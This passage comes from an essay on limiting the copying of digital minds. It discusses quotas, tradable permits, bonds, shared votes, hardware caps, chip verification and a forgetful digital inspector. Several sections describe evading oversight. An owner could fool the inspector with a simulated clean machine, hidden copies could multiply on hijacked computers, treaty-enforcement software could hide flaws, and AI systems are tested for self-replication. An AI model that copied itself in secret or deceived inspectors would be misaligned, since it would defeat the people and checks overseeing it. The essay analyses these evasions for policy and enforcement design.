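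The historical record is mixed. John List and Shelby Gerking found in 2000 that environmental quality had not generally declined when the Reagan administration gave American states more control over environmental policy. But many governments have cut their corporate tax rates since the 1980s, and in 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate for large multinationals to limit tax competition. Assadi adds that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and lighter restrictions would probably make those countries more competitive. States can therefore keep some costly rules for a long time.

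This is weak evidence that limits on copying would last. A costly rule today might reduce a country's growth by a fraction of a percentage point. If A grew by 3 per cent a year and B by 4 per cent, B would need about 475 years to catch up. Limits on copying would also be much more tempting to repeal. A's landowners could eventually earn a hundred times as much if A became as crowded as B, so they would have a strong reason to campaign for repeal. In Tiebout's model, people also already have their preferences when they choose a town, but B can create residents who like its laws.

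Assadi gives two reasons why today's freedom from competitive pressure might not last. Most states are now far richer than survival requires, but they may not stay that rich once growth reaches physical limits. Technology also changes so quickly that the best institutions for one period don't have time to take over before the next begins. If technology stabilized, selection among states would have enough time to work.

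### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's fishers

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin made a case for coercion that resembles the case for limiting copying. He imagined herders sharing a pasture. Suppose there are ten, and an extra cow earns its owner 100 but does 300 worth of damage to the grass. The owner bears only 30 of the damage, so he adds the cow, and the others do the same until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought parents in a welfare state were in the same position, because other people pay part of the cost of their children. He argued that appeals to conscience would make things worse in the long run, since people who listened would have fewer children than those who didn't. So he called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

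Hardin also conceded that if every family had to live on its own resources and bore the full burden of having too many children, the public would have no interest in controlling family size. B is in that position once global law has fixed the shares. Hardin's argument therefore supports a global limit on copying only where one polity can shift the burden to others, through unclaimed territory, headcount payments or war. Even where it can't, the children bear a burden they didn't choose, which may be a reason to protect them but is separate from his argument about shared resources.

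Assadi notes that Hardin saw only two solutions, state management and private property, and that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed there were others. One of her cases was the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers agreed on a limited number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that the boats didn't interfere with each other. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Villages in Switzerland and Japan have managed common land without the state for centuries.

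Ostrom used such cases to list conditions that lasting arrangements tended to meet. These arrangements have clear rules about who may use the resource, and the rules suit local circumstances. Users can take part in changing the rules, and monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start small and increase with repeated offences. Users can settle disputes at little expense, outside governments let them organise, and large systems have several layers of organisation.

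Copying would make several of these conditions harder to meet. If a copy inherits her original's membership, there is no longer a clear limit on who may use the resource. If copies can vote on the rules, one member can outvote everyone else by copying herself. Monitoring is easy in Alanya because a fisher who arrives at his spot can see a rival's boat there, but an extra mind in a data centre is not visible from outside. Small penalties work only if small offences stay small, and a mind that doubles its number every day would have about a thousand copies ten days after its first warning.

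But the fishers of Alanya controlled the number of licences and spots, and extra children had no claim to either, so they didn't need to control how many children a fisher had. A digital polity could likewise control hardware or electricity and give new copies no automatic share. Ostrom's cases therefore suggest that communities may be better at managing the resources copies need than at managing copying itself. They also suggest a modest role for the singleton as the outermost layer, which recognises each polity's right to make such rules and settles disputes between polities.

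### Three ways to stop the competition

Assadi considers three conditions that could keep competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that hardly anyone wants. Polities could coordinate so strongly that none of them adopts such practices. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that a polity can ignore its competitors. If competition is sure to decide the future when all three conditions are missing, the chance that it does so is at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of no world government, a 60 per cent chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 50 per cent chance of no defensive advantage if both are missing should put the chance that competition decides the future at 15 per cent or more.

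A defensive advantage let the people of the Andaman Islands go on hunting and gathering after farmers had taken over the mainland, because for a long time the farmers had no ships that could reach the islands. A peacekeeper that reliably prevented invasions would protect A in much the same way, but it would not help A in a race for empty territory, because A can't defend land it hasn't reached.

Coordination without a world government sometimes works. Assadi cites the international campaign to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. An agreement to limit copying would be harder to keep, since each party gains a lot by cheating and a small polity that stays outside can overtake the rest. One proposal is for members to deposit money that they lose if they are caught breaking the agreement. If a year of secret copying is worth 10 billion to a polity, and it has a 50 per cent chance of being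 caught, the deposit has to be more than 20 billion. The deposit would have to rise as copying became more profitable.

Polities could also build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement automatically. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two rivals might design one together, or that the less skilled side might design it and the more skilled side inspect it. The first method fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't find, and the second fails if the less skilled side can't build a good enough machine. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest to write innocent-looking warhead-inspection software that would secretly accept fakes. The winner's program changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a nuclear warhead. A program that counts a rival's digital minds could contain a similar trick.

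If every polity joined an agreement that could enforce itself, the world would have a singleton that limits copying, since Bostrom's definition includes stable alliances. In *What is a Singleton?*, he would even count a set of values and everyone who held them as a single agency if all advanced cultures came to accept those values. Assadi concedes that the line between coordination and government can be unclear, and isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation in the 1780s.

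So an agreement among all polities is an alternative to a world government, but not to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. A and a few like-minded polities could instead form a voluntary club, limiting copying among themselves and refusing to trade with anyone who didn't. B could stay outside, so the club could survive only if B's growth didn't threaten its members. For that, the singleton would first have to secure borders and set a rule for unclaimed territory.

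### Stepping in late

The singleton might not need a policy on copying if it could wait to act until local limits fail. In the two-polity example, B reaches 5 per cent of the world's resources after about four and a half years and half of them about eight years after that, so a singleton that noticed B at 5 per cent would have plenty of time to respond.

It would have much less time at the monthly doubling that Hanson expects. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that this rate would make the em economy thousands to perhaps billions of times bigger than the human economy within two years. If B doubled every month while A still grew by 5 per cent a year, B's share would rise from 5 per cent to half in little more than four months, and a human legislature might not have agreed on definitions by then.

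A singleton that intervenes late also has to deal with minds that already exist. If B doubles its population every month for a year, it ends up with 4,096 minds for every one it started with. To restore the original number, the singleton would have to delete or store 4,095 of every 4,096, and if they are persons, that is far worse than preventing their creation. It could instead freeze B's resources at their current level, but B would then keep everything it had gained. Other polities that expected a freeze would copy as fast as they could before it.

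A singleton can remove this incentive by fixing the shares at the start. Extra copies then give B no more territory, so the singleton no longer has to keep up with B's growth. The share of resources under local limits changes only when a polity repeals its law, and a repeal is much easier to notice than a hidden army. If one of a hundred equal polities gives in to its landowners and repeals its limits, 99 per cent of the world's resources are still under limits. A steward concerned about what its members value could wait until many more had done the same, and a peacekeeper might never need to act.

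Waiting to intervene until a colony abandons its limits doesn't work across interstellar distances. If the colony were a hundred light years away, the news would take a hundred years to arrive and the response at least another hundred. Bostrom therefore suggested that a singleton give colonists a basic desire to obey its laws before they leave. One of those laws would require any offspring to have the same desire, with stricter checks as technology improved. The singleton could also postpone wide colonisation until it knew how to instil this desire reliably. Such a law would regulate reproduction even if the singleton's mandate were otherwise very narrow, but it would only govern what new minds want, and the colony would still decide how many to create.

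## How copying could be limited and the limits enforced

A legislature that wants to limit copying could regulate the number of minds, the funding for each one, the votes and property that copies can claim, the profit from copying, or the supply of machines. The table compares the main instruments.

| Instrument | What it fixes | What it prevents | Easiest way round it | Must it be global? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
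| Population quota | Number of minds | Growth in voters and recipients | Run the permitted minds faster | Not to protect a polity's own votes and payments |
| Tradable permits | Number of new minds a year | Growth in voters and recipients | Copy in secret | Not to protect a polity's own votes and payments |
| Bond | Income behind each mind | Minds that nobody can support | Run copies very slowly | No |
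| Shared votes and property | Total claims of a family | Gaining votes or payments by copying | Pass off a copy as a stranger | No |
| Taxes and subsidies | Reward for multiplying | One kind of mind displacing another | Imitate the subsidised kind | Yes, if untaxed rivals would take over |
| Hardware cap | Computing power | Growth in numbers and in speed | Use more efficient software | Yes, if residents can rent machines abroad |

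### Quotas and Boulding's licences

A state with a million members could set a permanent population quota of one million. It would then know what its income floor costs and how many votes it takes to win an election. But someone has to choose the number and defend it against both people who want to make copies and people who want fewer competitors.

A quota on living minds could also shorten lives. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds and give their hardware to newer ones. A quota adds to that pressure because an old mind takes up a scarce place in the quota as well as hardware. An employer with 1,000 places who replaced every worker daily would create 365,000 minds a year without exceeding the quota. The state could limit how many minds are created instead of how many are alive, but it would need an exception for replacing minds lost in accidents.

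If every mind may make one copy per decade and can't sell that right, fast copiers can't outgrow anyone else who uses their allowance. This rule stops selection better than most alternatives, but it is wasteful because a piano player who doesn't want a copy can't pass her allowance to a lawyer who does.

In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a way to avoid this waste for human births. *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006) quotes his plan at length. Every girl approaching adulthood would receive a certificate for about 2.2 children, or whatever number let each generation replace itself. Ten units, each called a "deci-child", would entitle a woman to one legal child, and she could buy units, inherit them or receive them as gifts. The government would set the total number of children, and trading would determine who had them.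 Boulding expected the rich and people who love children to buy from "the poor, the nuns, the maiden aunts".

He also expected incomes to become more equal, because the rich would have many children and become poor while the poor would have few and become rich. This probably wouldn't happen with copies. A child costs her parents money for years, but a digital lawyer can start work the day after her maker buys the permit, so a family that buys many permits may get richer.

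Permits for copies could be very valuable. Suppose a mind costs 10 a year to run and earns 100. At 3 per cent interest, a permit to make her is worth up to 3,000 to whoever can collect the surplus of 90 a year. If the state lets its population grow by 1 per cent a year, it can give each mind a hundredth of a permit annually. A mind who never copies herself could sell her share for 30 a year, three times what she needs to live. As long as wages stayed that high, the permits would work like an income floor, and copying couldn't bankrupt it because the permit buyers would fund the floor.

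But the sellers also give up their share of the future population, so tradable permits can limit population growth without preventing selection for fast copying. If fast copiers start as 1 per cent of the population and buy every permit, they make up half of it after about 69 years, although the total never grows by more than 1 per cent a year.

De la Croix and Gosseries used data from 158 countries to model who would gain from trading birth permits. They assumed that poorer parents already have more children. In their model, the poor keep having more children and buy permits from the rich when permits are cheap, but have fewer children and sell permits when they are expensive. The trade starts to favour the poor at a price of about 45. A limit of 1.2 children per person gave a price of about 21, while a stricter limit of one child gave about 56. If permits for copies were as valuable as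 in the example above and everyone started with an equal allowance, minds that copy would pay those that don't.

In another version of the model, countries received permits in proportion to their existing birth rates, which increased poor countries' gains by about half. Applied to copying, this method would reward whichever polity had copied most before the scheme began. The usual remedy is to use figures from a year before anyone thought of the scheme, but that year would come before digital minds existed, so every polity's figure would be zero.

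Unlicensed births are another problem. In 1975 David Heer suggested that the government could buy back one permit for every unlicensed baby, which would keep the total on target. This works while unlicensed births are rare. If a pirate made a million copies of a digital mind overnight, the state would have to spend three billion on permits at the price above or let the population exceed its limit.

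### A bond for every mind

Requiring a bond could limit copying without anyone having to choose a total number of copies. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could make a baby every few minutes, and suggest that parents might first have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. For a digital mind, the bond would mainly have to cover its running cost, which continues for as long as the mind exists.

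Suppose a mind needs 10 units a year for ever, and safe investments pay 3 per cent after inflation. The fund that yields 10 a year without shrinking is:

10 / 0.03 ≈ 333

A lawyer with an endowment of 1,000 can therefore support three minds, including herself. She can make two copies and give each a third of her wealth. Someone has to earn or raise another 333 before the family can have a fourth member.

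The authority decides only how much income a mind needs. The size of the economy then limits how many minds there can be, and the production formula used earlier for wages gives the maximum. If a is one third, the owners of land, energy and materials receive a third of output. Bonds must be invested in those assets, and the income from them must cover every mind's running costs, so total running costs can't exceed a third of output. Without bonds, copying would continue until running costs reached two thirds of output.

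In the formula, this means that the population stops at an eighth of its unrestricted size and the wage stops at twice running cost. Nobody had to choose the figure of an eighth, which depends on the owners' share of output. If owners received more than half of output, a bond that covered only running cost wouldn't limit copying at all. The interest rate doesn't affect the figure, because a lower rate makes each bond larger but also raises the value of the assets that back it.

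The bond also does not stop selection for the minds that earn most and spend most on copies. Suppose a workaholic lawyer earns 22 a year and a piano player earns 20, and their bonds already pay their living costs. The workaholic saves everything she earns and can pay for another copy after about 12.7 years. The piano player spends half her wages on concerts and needs about 23.4 years. If both families continue like this, and the workaholics start as 1 per cent of the population, the two groups are equal in size after about 183 years, compared with 48 weeks in the earlier example.

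The law would also have to specify how fast a life the bond must pay for. Hanson told io9 that very cheap ems might run at a thousandth of human speed. Since hardware costs are roughly proportional to speed, 333 units could support one mind at normal speed or a thousand very slow ones. He also expected most em workers to live for only one working day, because an em who works eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware per hour of work as one who rests for the other sixteen. A single bond passed from each copy to the next could support 365 such lives a year. A bond therefore limits how many minds exist at once, but it protects a mind from a short life only if that mind owns it and nobody else can reclaim it.

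A lender could also provide the money for the bond and take the interest out of the copy's wages. The copy would still have enough to live on if she lost her job, and the lender's wealth would still limit how many copies he could fund, but most of the profit would go to him. The authority would need a record of all bonds, or the same 333 units could be pledged for several minds.

### Dividing votes and property

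A state can limit what copies may claim instead of limiting their number. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with their duplicates. A lawyer who made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy, so together they would still have only one vote. The state could likewise make one income-floor payment per family, meaning the original and all the copies.

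Enforcement would be fairly easy because the state wouldn't have to search for hidden copies to protect its elections. A copy who wants to vote has to come forward, and the state can then check who made her. But a hidden copy can evade a quota, a bond or a tax while she works and earns money, the activities those measures are meant to regulate.

Property is harder to divide fairly. If each copy received an equal share of her maker's wealth, a lawyer with 1,000 units who made 99 copies would be left with 10. That would make most rich people cautious about copying, but it wouldn't deter a mind with no property to lose or a firm whose digital workers own nothing. To prevent poverty, the rule would need a minimum share for each copy, which would make it much the same as a bond.

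A shared vote also becomes harder to justify as copies grow apart. Twenty years after copying, two copies of a lawyer may have different careers, friends and politics. The state could let a copy leave her family and become a full citizen, but if leaving were unrestricted, a family could gain votes by sending its members away. One solution is to limit how many copies can do this each year, perhaps linking the limit to economic growth, and put the others on a waiting list. This brings back a population quota, but it limits only the number of new citizens, not the number of minds.

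Someone might also alter a copy, or train a new mind to share her opinions, and claim that the two are unrelated. Comparing the minds wouldn't show whether this was true, since strangers can also agree about politics. The state would need to know who made each mind. It would also have to decide whether a company that trains a million voters should share one vote with them, have no vote to share, or be forbidden to train them.

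### Changing which minds multiply

Bostrom considered a ban on outsourcing to prevent a future in which emulations outsource their mental faculties until nobody conscious is left. He called the ban crude and costly, because outsourcing is the best way to do many tasks. He preferred to subsidise conscious minds that keep their own faculties and to tax outsourcing just enough for those minds to continue to thrive. Businesses would still outsource the tasks where outsourcing was most profitable. He also suggested restricting the property rights of minds that lack consciousness or any taste for leisure.

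Suppose that workaholics earn 11 a year, piano players earn 10, and both spend the same fraction of their income on copies. The two families grow equally fast if a transfer leaves them with equal incomes. How large it must be depends on how many there are of each:

| Workaholics' share of the population | Tax on each workaholic | Subsidy to each piano player |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 4.5% | 0.50 |
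| 99% | 0.1% | 0.99 |

An authority that waits until workaholics are 99 per cent of the population needs only a tiny tax, but it can preserve piano players only as a small minority. If it acts early, it preserves them as a majority, but it has to tax away nearly all of the workaholics' advantage.

The tax works only if officials can tell the two kinds apart. A workaholic could sit at the piano for an hour while thinking about contracts, or let an unconscious module play for her. An auditor with access to her mind might detect the first trick. The second would be harder to detect because there is no accepted test for consciousness. A subsidy for conscious minds would also reward anyone who could build a convincing imitation. An income tax with the same rules for every kind of mind would be easier to collect, but it would affect selection only to the extent that workaholics earned more.

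If Bostrom is right about competition between polities, taxes depend more on having a singleton than any of the other instruments.

### Limiting the machines

Under a cap on hardware, the authority sets the total computing power, and owners decide whether to run a few fast minds or many slow ones. This removes the incentive to run minds faster, because a mind at twice the speed uses about twice as much of the cap. The authority also does not have to decide whether several conversations with one AI system involve one instance or many.

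Under a fixed cap on computing power, the number of minds would still grow if software improved. If the computing power needed to run a mind halved every year, the cap would allow about a thousand times as many minds after ten years. The authority would have to keep lowering the cap, which would also leave less computing power for weather forecasts and medical research. A limit on electricity has the same weakness, although electricity use is easier to measure than what a program is doing.

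A cap also doesn't determine who gets the machines. If owners rent them to the highest bidder, the minds that earn most per unit of computing power get them, so selection may become harsher than before. The state could avoid this by giving each family a fixed share of computing power that the family couldn't sell. Families could then make as many copies as they liked within their share. This resembles the global law described earlier that fixes each polity's share of land and energy.

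A state with a hardware cap also has to decide how to treat machines abroad, since its residents could run their copies there. Local caps are enough to save electricity or protect a city from overheating, but a cap meant to limit the number of minds has to cover everywhere those minds could run.

### The inspector that forgets

Quotas, bonds and taxes all require someone to know what runs on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that could find out without exposing anyone's legitimate secrets. The inspector would be a mind with full access to the machine. It would examine everything, report whether it found a crime, and then discard its memory of the inspection. Its source code could be public, so both the owner and the authority could check how it works.

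In an inspection for unauthorized copies, the owner might cut his machine off from the network and let the authority start an inspector on it. The inspector would look for minds that have no permit or bond and report only "violation" or "no violation". The operator would then erase the inspector or return it to its state before the inspection. A law firm could admit the inspector without worrying that it would reveal clients' secrets.

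Even such short messages could leak secrets. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from a million, so an authority free to choose the questions could learn a great deal. Both sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance. The owner would also need proof that nobody kept a second copy of the inspector with its memories intact.

An owner who controls the machine might deceive the inspector by simulating a computer with no illegal copies on it and letting the inspector search that while the illegal copies run elsewhere. If the inspector's source code were public, he could test disguises on his own copy of the inspector until one worked. To prevent this, the authority might need to bring its own hardware or seal trusted parts into every machine at the factory.

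Inspectors would also be digital minds, with each instance running for an hour or less. If the authority inspected a billion machines every week, it would start 52 billion instances a year, each a full mind. A law requiring a bond for every new mind would have to exempt the inspectors or make inspections extremely expensive. A simpler program that isn't a mind would avoid this problem, but it might not recognise a deliberately disguised mind.

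Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that wider use of cryptography may make some things easier to hide. Data under ordinary encryption must be decrypted before a machine can use it, so an inspector with full access to the machine could see a running mind. Other methods compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but they are currently far slower than ordinary computing, so a mind hidden this way would need much more hardware and energy. If these methods became much more efficient, the authority would have to demand the keys, ban the methods, or accept that it could limit only the machines and not what people did with them.

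### Pirated and hidden copies

Shulman thought emulations would be more tempting to pirate than any software has been, because emulation labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than any program does today. A firm that stole one emulation of a trained lawyer could run as many copies as its hardware allowed and pay only for the hardware. Pirates would not post bonds or apply for permits, so a rule that makes legal copying more expensive also makes piracy more profitable.

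Hanson told io9 that thieves could torture a stolen copy to extract secrets, or enslave it to compete with the original, and that even a credible threat to do so would give them power. He expected most ems to guard against theft, although some might offer themselves as "open source" ems whom anyone could copy. A list of authorised owners would not help to control such a mind once it was public. Bostrom and Shulman also note that an instance could sell the valuable software it consists of. They suggest that the law may have to restrict such sales, because otherwise nobody would invest in training minds.

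When the authority finds illegal copies, it can punish the pirate and confiscate his machines, but deleting the copies would kill people for someone else's crime. If it lets them live, it has to find the money for their upkeep, and pirates who wanted the minds to exist will have succeeded. If the pirate is rich, a fine large enough to fund a bond for every illegal copy would solve this. Otherwise, the public would have to pay.

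How far a hidden group can grow depends on its machines. Suppose ten unlicensed copies double every week, and each needs one kilowatt of power:

| Weeks | Hidden minds | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 kilowatts |
| 5 | 320 | 320 kilowatts |
| 10 | about 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 15 | about 330,000 | 330 megawatts |
| 20 | about 10 million | 10 gigawatts |
| 29 | about 5 billion | 5,400 gigawatts |

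At first the group could fit in a private house. By week 20 it needs about as much power as ten large nuclear reactors produce, and by week 29 it needs more electricity than the world generates today. Even if each mind were efficient enough to run on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain uses, the group would reach the same power levels less than six weeks later.

Long before then, it would run short of machines. Somebody has to make, deliver and cool millions of chips. In the em cities that Hanson described to io9, pipes for cooling fluid take up about half the volume. An authority that tracked chips from the factory and looked for unexplained heat could probably find a hidden city without knowing what its computers were running.

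But the group could stop growing at 10,000 minds and stay hidden for years. Whether that matters depends on what the limit is for. Ten thousand hidden lawyers in an economy of billions have almost no effect on wages, elections or the mix of values, so an authority concerned with those effects could ignore the group until it grew. A peacekeeper guarding against one particular dangerous system can't ignore even a single instance. AI developers and government institutes already test whether AI systems can copy themselves to other machines and keep running there.

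Hidden minds could also take over machines that already exist. Bostrom and Shulman warn that cyberattacks may lend themselves to hitting many targets at once, because many computers share the same weaknesses. If ten thousand copies each ran on a different hijacked computer, no single electricity bill would look suspicious. Copies that replaced work those computers were already doing would use no extra power. Records of chips and energy can therefore limit how large a hidden population becomes, but they can't show that a particular machine is doing what its owner claims.

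### What a chip can prove

Some methods for checking the use of AI chips need no digital inspector. The time a chip takes to answer a signal limits how far away it can be. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the sender. Some chips can also sign a statement, which is hard to forge, of which software they have loaded. An inspector could check an operator's records by rerunning a random sample of the calculations and comparing the results.

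These methods suit rules about large training runs, where the main questions are how many chips a company has, where they are and whether they have worked together for months on one task. Counting minds is much harder. Suppose an authority knows that 1,000 chips in one building ran an approved program for ten hours. It knows how much computing took place, but not whether the program ran one fast mind or a hundred slow ones.

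The operator could add a counter to the program to record each new instance, and the chip could confirm that it had loaded the version with the counter. This would work for honest developers who use standard software. But many programs can run other programs inside themselves, and if the approved program can too, a mind might run inside it without being counted. The authority would also have to decide which programs count as minds before the total could be meaningful. Chip verification could therefore help enforce a hardware cap fairly soon, but a population quota would need much better methods and a legal definition of a mind, which doesn't exist yet.

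### Colonies too far away to inspect

An inspector sent to a distant colony would arrive too late. Shulman thought that emulations would probably try to create a singleton if they could, but only "before dispersal in space rendered this infeasible". After dispersal, the means of enforcement would have to travel with the colonists, either as an inspector on the probe or as the built-in desire to obey the singleton's laws that Bostrom describes.

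Bostrom wanted ever stricter checks to bring the probability of defection close to zero. For the total number of expected defections to stay small, the risk per colony has to fall faster than the number of colonies grows. Suppose the first colony has a 1 in 1,000 chance of abandoning the law, and each colony founds two others that are half as likely as it is to do so. Every generation then adds the same expected number of defections, and after 1,000 generations there would have been about one on average. A colony that defected and copied without limit could then grow much faster than its neighbours.

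A bond or a permit would be almost useless at such distances, because the authority couldn't collect a payment or verify an account for centuries. A limit on energy would last longer if the probe's inspector controlled the colony's power supply. But the colonists would have to trust that inspector completely, because they couldn't appeal to anyone within a human lifetime.

### Few rules or little intrusion

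An authority with only one rule could count as minimal even if it had access to every computer and inspected each one daily. Bostrom's "minimalist" singleton is almost the opposite, since it has a broad mandate but interferes little. A singleton with few rules can therefore be more intrusive than one with many.

Inspecting a digital mind's computer also means inspecting her thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman argue that the law may even have to cover what an AI does inside its own mind, because a powerful AI could create conscious beings there and abuse them. The same AI could run an unlicensed copy of a lawyer as part of its thinking. To fully enforce a limit on copying, the authority would have to monitor the private thoughts of any mind large enough to contain another.

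Inspection would also make it easy to add rules. Bostrom and Shulman mention minimum wages, worker safety, gambling and drugs as things regulators might want to control inside computers once most citizens live there. A singleton might build its inspectors to enforce a single limit on copying, but a later government could have them look for other things at almost no extra cost. People who objected would have no other country to move to.

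People usually want a singleton to be minimal because nobody outside it can correct its mistakes. This is as good a reason to limit what it can monitor as to limit what it can forbid. Shared votes and fixed payments to polities require only a public register, because anyone claiming a vote or a payment has to come forward. Fixed shares of land and energy require border controls and meters. A peacekeeper also has to know what the largest data centres are running, but it need not monitor small computers unless a single instance could endanger the peace. Enforcing a quota, a bond for every mind or a tax on certain kinds of mind would require access to every computer on which an unregistered copy could earn a living.

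## Objections to limiting copying

Liberal societies let people decide for themselves whether to have children, and they regard officials who interfere as abusing their power. Limits on copying would restrict a similar choice for digital minds. Suppose a digital lawyer has saved enough money to support one copy of herself for as long as the copy lives. Her state refuses her permission because this year's quota is full, while the human couple next door, who are expecting their third child, needed no permission. The lawyer has a serious complaint, even if the limits would protect wages, elections and the income floor.

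### The baby reactor

Shulman and Bostrom concede that limits on digital reproduction would infringe reproductive liberty if a state applied them to humans as we are now. They therefore ask whether we could endorse the same limits for humans who could reproduce as easily as software. The machine mentioned earlier, which turns garden debris into babies, illustrates this case. If human societies would restrict such machines to keep their welfare systems solvent, restricting digital copying for the same reason can't simply be prejudice against software. Shulman and Bostrom treat elections the same way. If humans could duplicate themselves exactly, they would amend their constitutions so that the side that could afford the most duplicates didn't automatically win. Rules that humans would accept in these conditions may also be acceptable for digital minds.

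The test draws on two principles that Bostrom had proposed with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of (substrate non-discrimination) or only in how they came into existence (ontogeny non-discrimination). An emulation therefore matters as much as a human with the same mind, and a new copy matters as much as the original.

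A quota that applies only to digital minds seems to violate the first principle. But Bostrom and Shulman point out that beings with equal moral status can have claims to different treatment. A hospital might give a life-saving drug to the younger of two patients because she would gain more from it, without implying that the older one matters less. They think the ease of copying may similarly justify different rules on reproduction.

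A legislature could also write a law that doesn't mention digital minds, such as one that limits every person to creating two new people a year. Hardly any human would notice, but the lawyer could reach her limit within hours. Anatole France mocked this kind of fairness when he praised the "majestic equality" of laws that forbid rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The reactor example partly answers his objection, because it requires humans to imagine being the ones the law affects.

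*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the substrate principle is badly named. Someone who believes that only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. The critique also questions whether fairness requires the same basic income for everyone. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and few people object. A state could likewise pay humans more than digital minds because humans need more to survive.

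Paying members according to need would delay the shortfall by only a few months. In the earlier example, an equal share of the state's 10 billion a year kept its million human members above subsistence for only one month. Suppose the state instead pays each human 5,000 and each digital mind 100, which is what each needs. The humans cost 5 billion, which leaves enough to support 50 million copies. If the membership still doubles every month, it outgrows the budget in a little under six months.

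### Minds that already want copies

The limits would also apply to minds that already exist and may badly want copies. The reactor test partly covers this case, since its would-be parents also exist already, and some might want a thousand children more than anything else. If the others may stop them from having that many, a state may sometimes stop the lawyer from making copies.

But people can already live without reactors, while a digital mind may need copying for ordinary purposes, such as moving to a new machine or recovering from an accident. A fair limit would have to exempt both. Humans who restricted reactors would also be making rules for themselves, whereas digital minds may live under a limit that humans passed before any digital mind could vote. A fairer test would ask people to choose a rule without knowing whether they would live under it as humans or as software.

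The thought experiment also concerns parents who can't support their children. It gives the state little reason to refuse a lawyer who can pay for her copy, and even less reason to stop fast copiers from spreading their values. The Amish multiply faster than their neighbours, but no liberal state would cap their births to protect everyone else's way of life. A defender of limits could reply that doubling every twenty years leaves time for persuasion and some Amish children leave, whereas copies may multiply within days and start with their original's values. This is a good reason to treat the cases differently, but it depends on the argument about selection rather than on the reactor example.

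The state may owe the lawyer compensation even if the limit is justified. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with those of their makers, may deserve compensation for restrictions that protect the public. A developer could save these AIs' computational states and compensate them after the danger has passed. The lawyer could similarly receive money or an early place in a later quota. Developers can often avoid the conflict when they create new minds. Bostrom and Shulman recommend creating minds whose preferences don't clash strongly with those of the existing population. Training a mind to crave copies in a state that forbids them would needlessly frustrate it.

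### More lives or better lives

A limit on copying prevents some lives that might have been good. Whether this is a loss depends on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, so creating a happy person makes the world better even if nobody would have missed her. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a consequence of this view, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. If ten billion people have wonderful lives worth 100 units each, their total well-being is one trillion units. If two trillion people have lives barely worth living, at one unit each, their total is two trillion. The second world is therefore better on the total view, which many people find very hard to believe. A vast population of digital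 minds that earn only enough to cover their running costs looks a lot like that second world.

But the total view doesn't always favour unrestricted copying, because extra minds lower the others' wages. In the earlier wage model, if copying stopped at an eighth of the population that open competition would produce, each mind would earn twice its running cost instead of just covering it. The limit would increase the minds' total well-being if a life at the higher income were more than eight times as good as a life at the lower one. If the two lives are worth 10 units and 1 unit, the minds' total is 10 units with the limit for every 8 without it. If they are worth 8 units and 5 units, it is only 8 for every 40. So the closer a life at the lower income is to being worthless, the less reason the total view gives to want a huge population living that way. The owners' well-being counts too, and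 in the model their income would be four times as high without the limit.

Person-affecting views follow the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On these views, copies that never exist have no complaint, so a limit on copying must be justified only to people who do exist. The lawyer who wanted a copy loses something, while her competitors keep higher fees. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict person-affecting view would give us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, and they expect most people to reject such a view.

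The Forum critique replies that two claims are being confused: that an action can be good only if it makes some particular person better off, and that creating happy people is neutral. A person can reject the first and accept the second. She might want whoever lives in 2200 to have a decent climate, yet not care whether there are eight billion or eighty billion of them. This seems right, and it gives supporters of limits a more plausible position than the strict view. Many philosophers add that we have strong reasons not to create miserable lives. Someone who accepts this and also thinks creating happy people is neutral would regulate how well new minds live but see no loss in keeping their number small.

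Hanson rejects the idea that limiting population growth harms nobody. When a reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 18* proposed replacing markets with universal abundance, Hanson answered that this would require strong limits on population growth, and therefore meant abundance for those who already exist and "the worse poverty possible for the not-yet-existing". People who never exist aren't poor, but a supporter of the total view can still object that the world would contain less well-being than it could.

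People who can't decide between these views might compromise. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds that are very efficient at turning resources into well-being, and 0.01 per cent to humans. On the total view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving those minds everything. They think it could be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as owning everything, because a digital economy would be so rich. The Forum critique notes that they don't fully explain why, although they presumably assume that extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich. It adds that Bostrom had earlier suggested humans might find expensive new ways to live extremely well.

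Another compromise is to limit copying only near Earth and only for a century. A supporter of the total view could accept this much more easily than a permanent limit everywhere. Bostrom and Shulman observe that, on total views, it doesn't matter where or when good lives occur, so these views could be satisfied mostly with distant galaxies in the far future.

### Life at running cost

In *Lift Up Your Eyes*, Hanson explains why a future of trillions of emulations living near subsistence doesn't horrify him. He argues that poor lives usually have plenty of joy and satisfaction, though less than rich ones, and that most lives in poor societies are well worth living.

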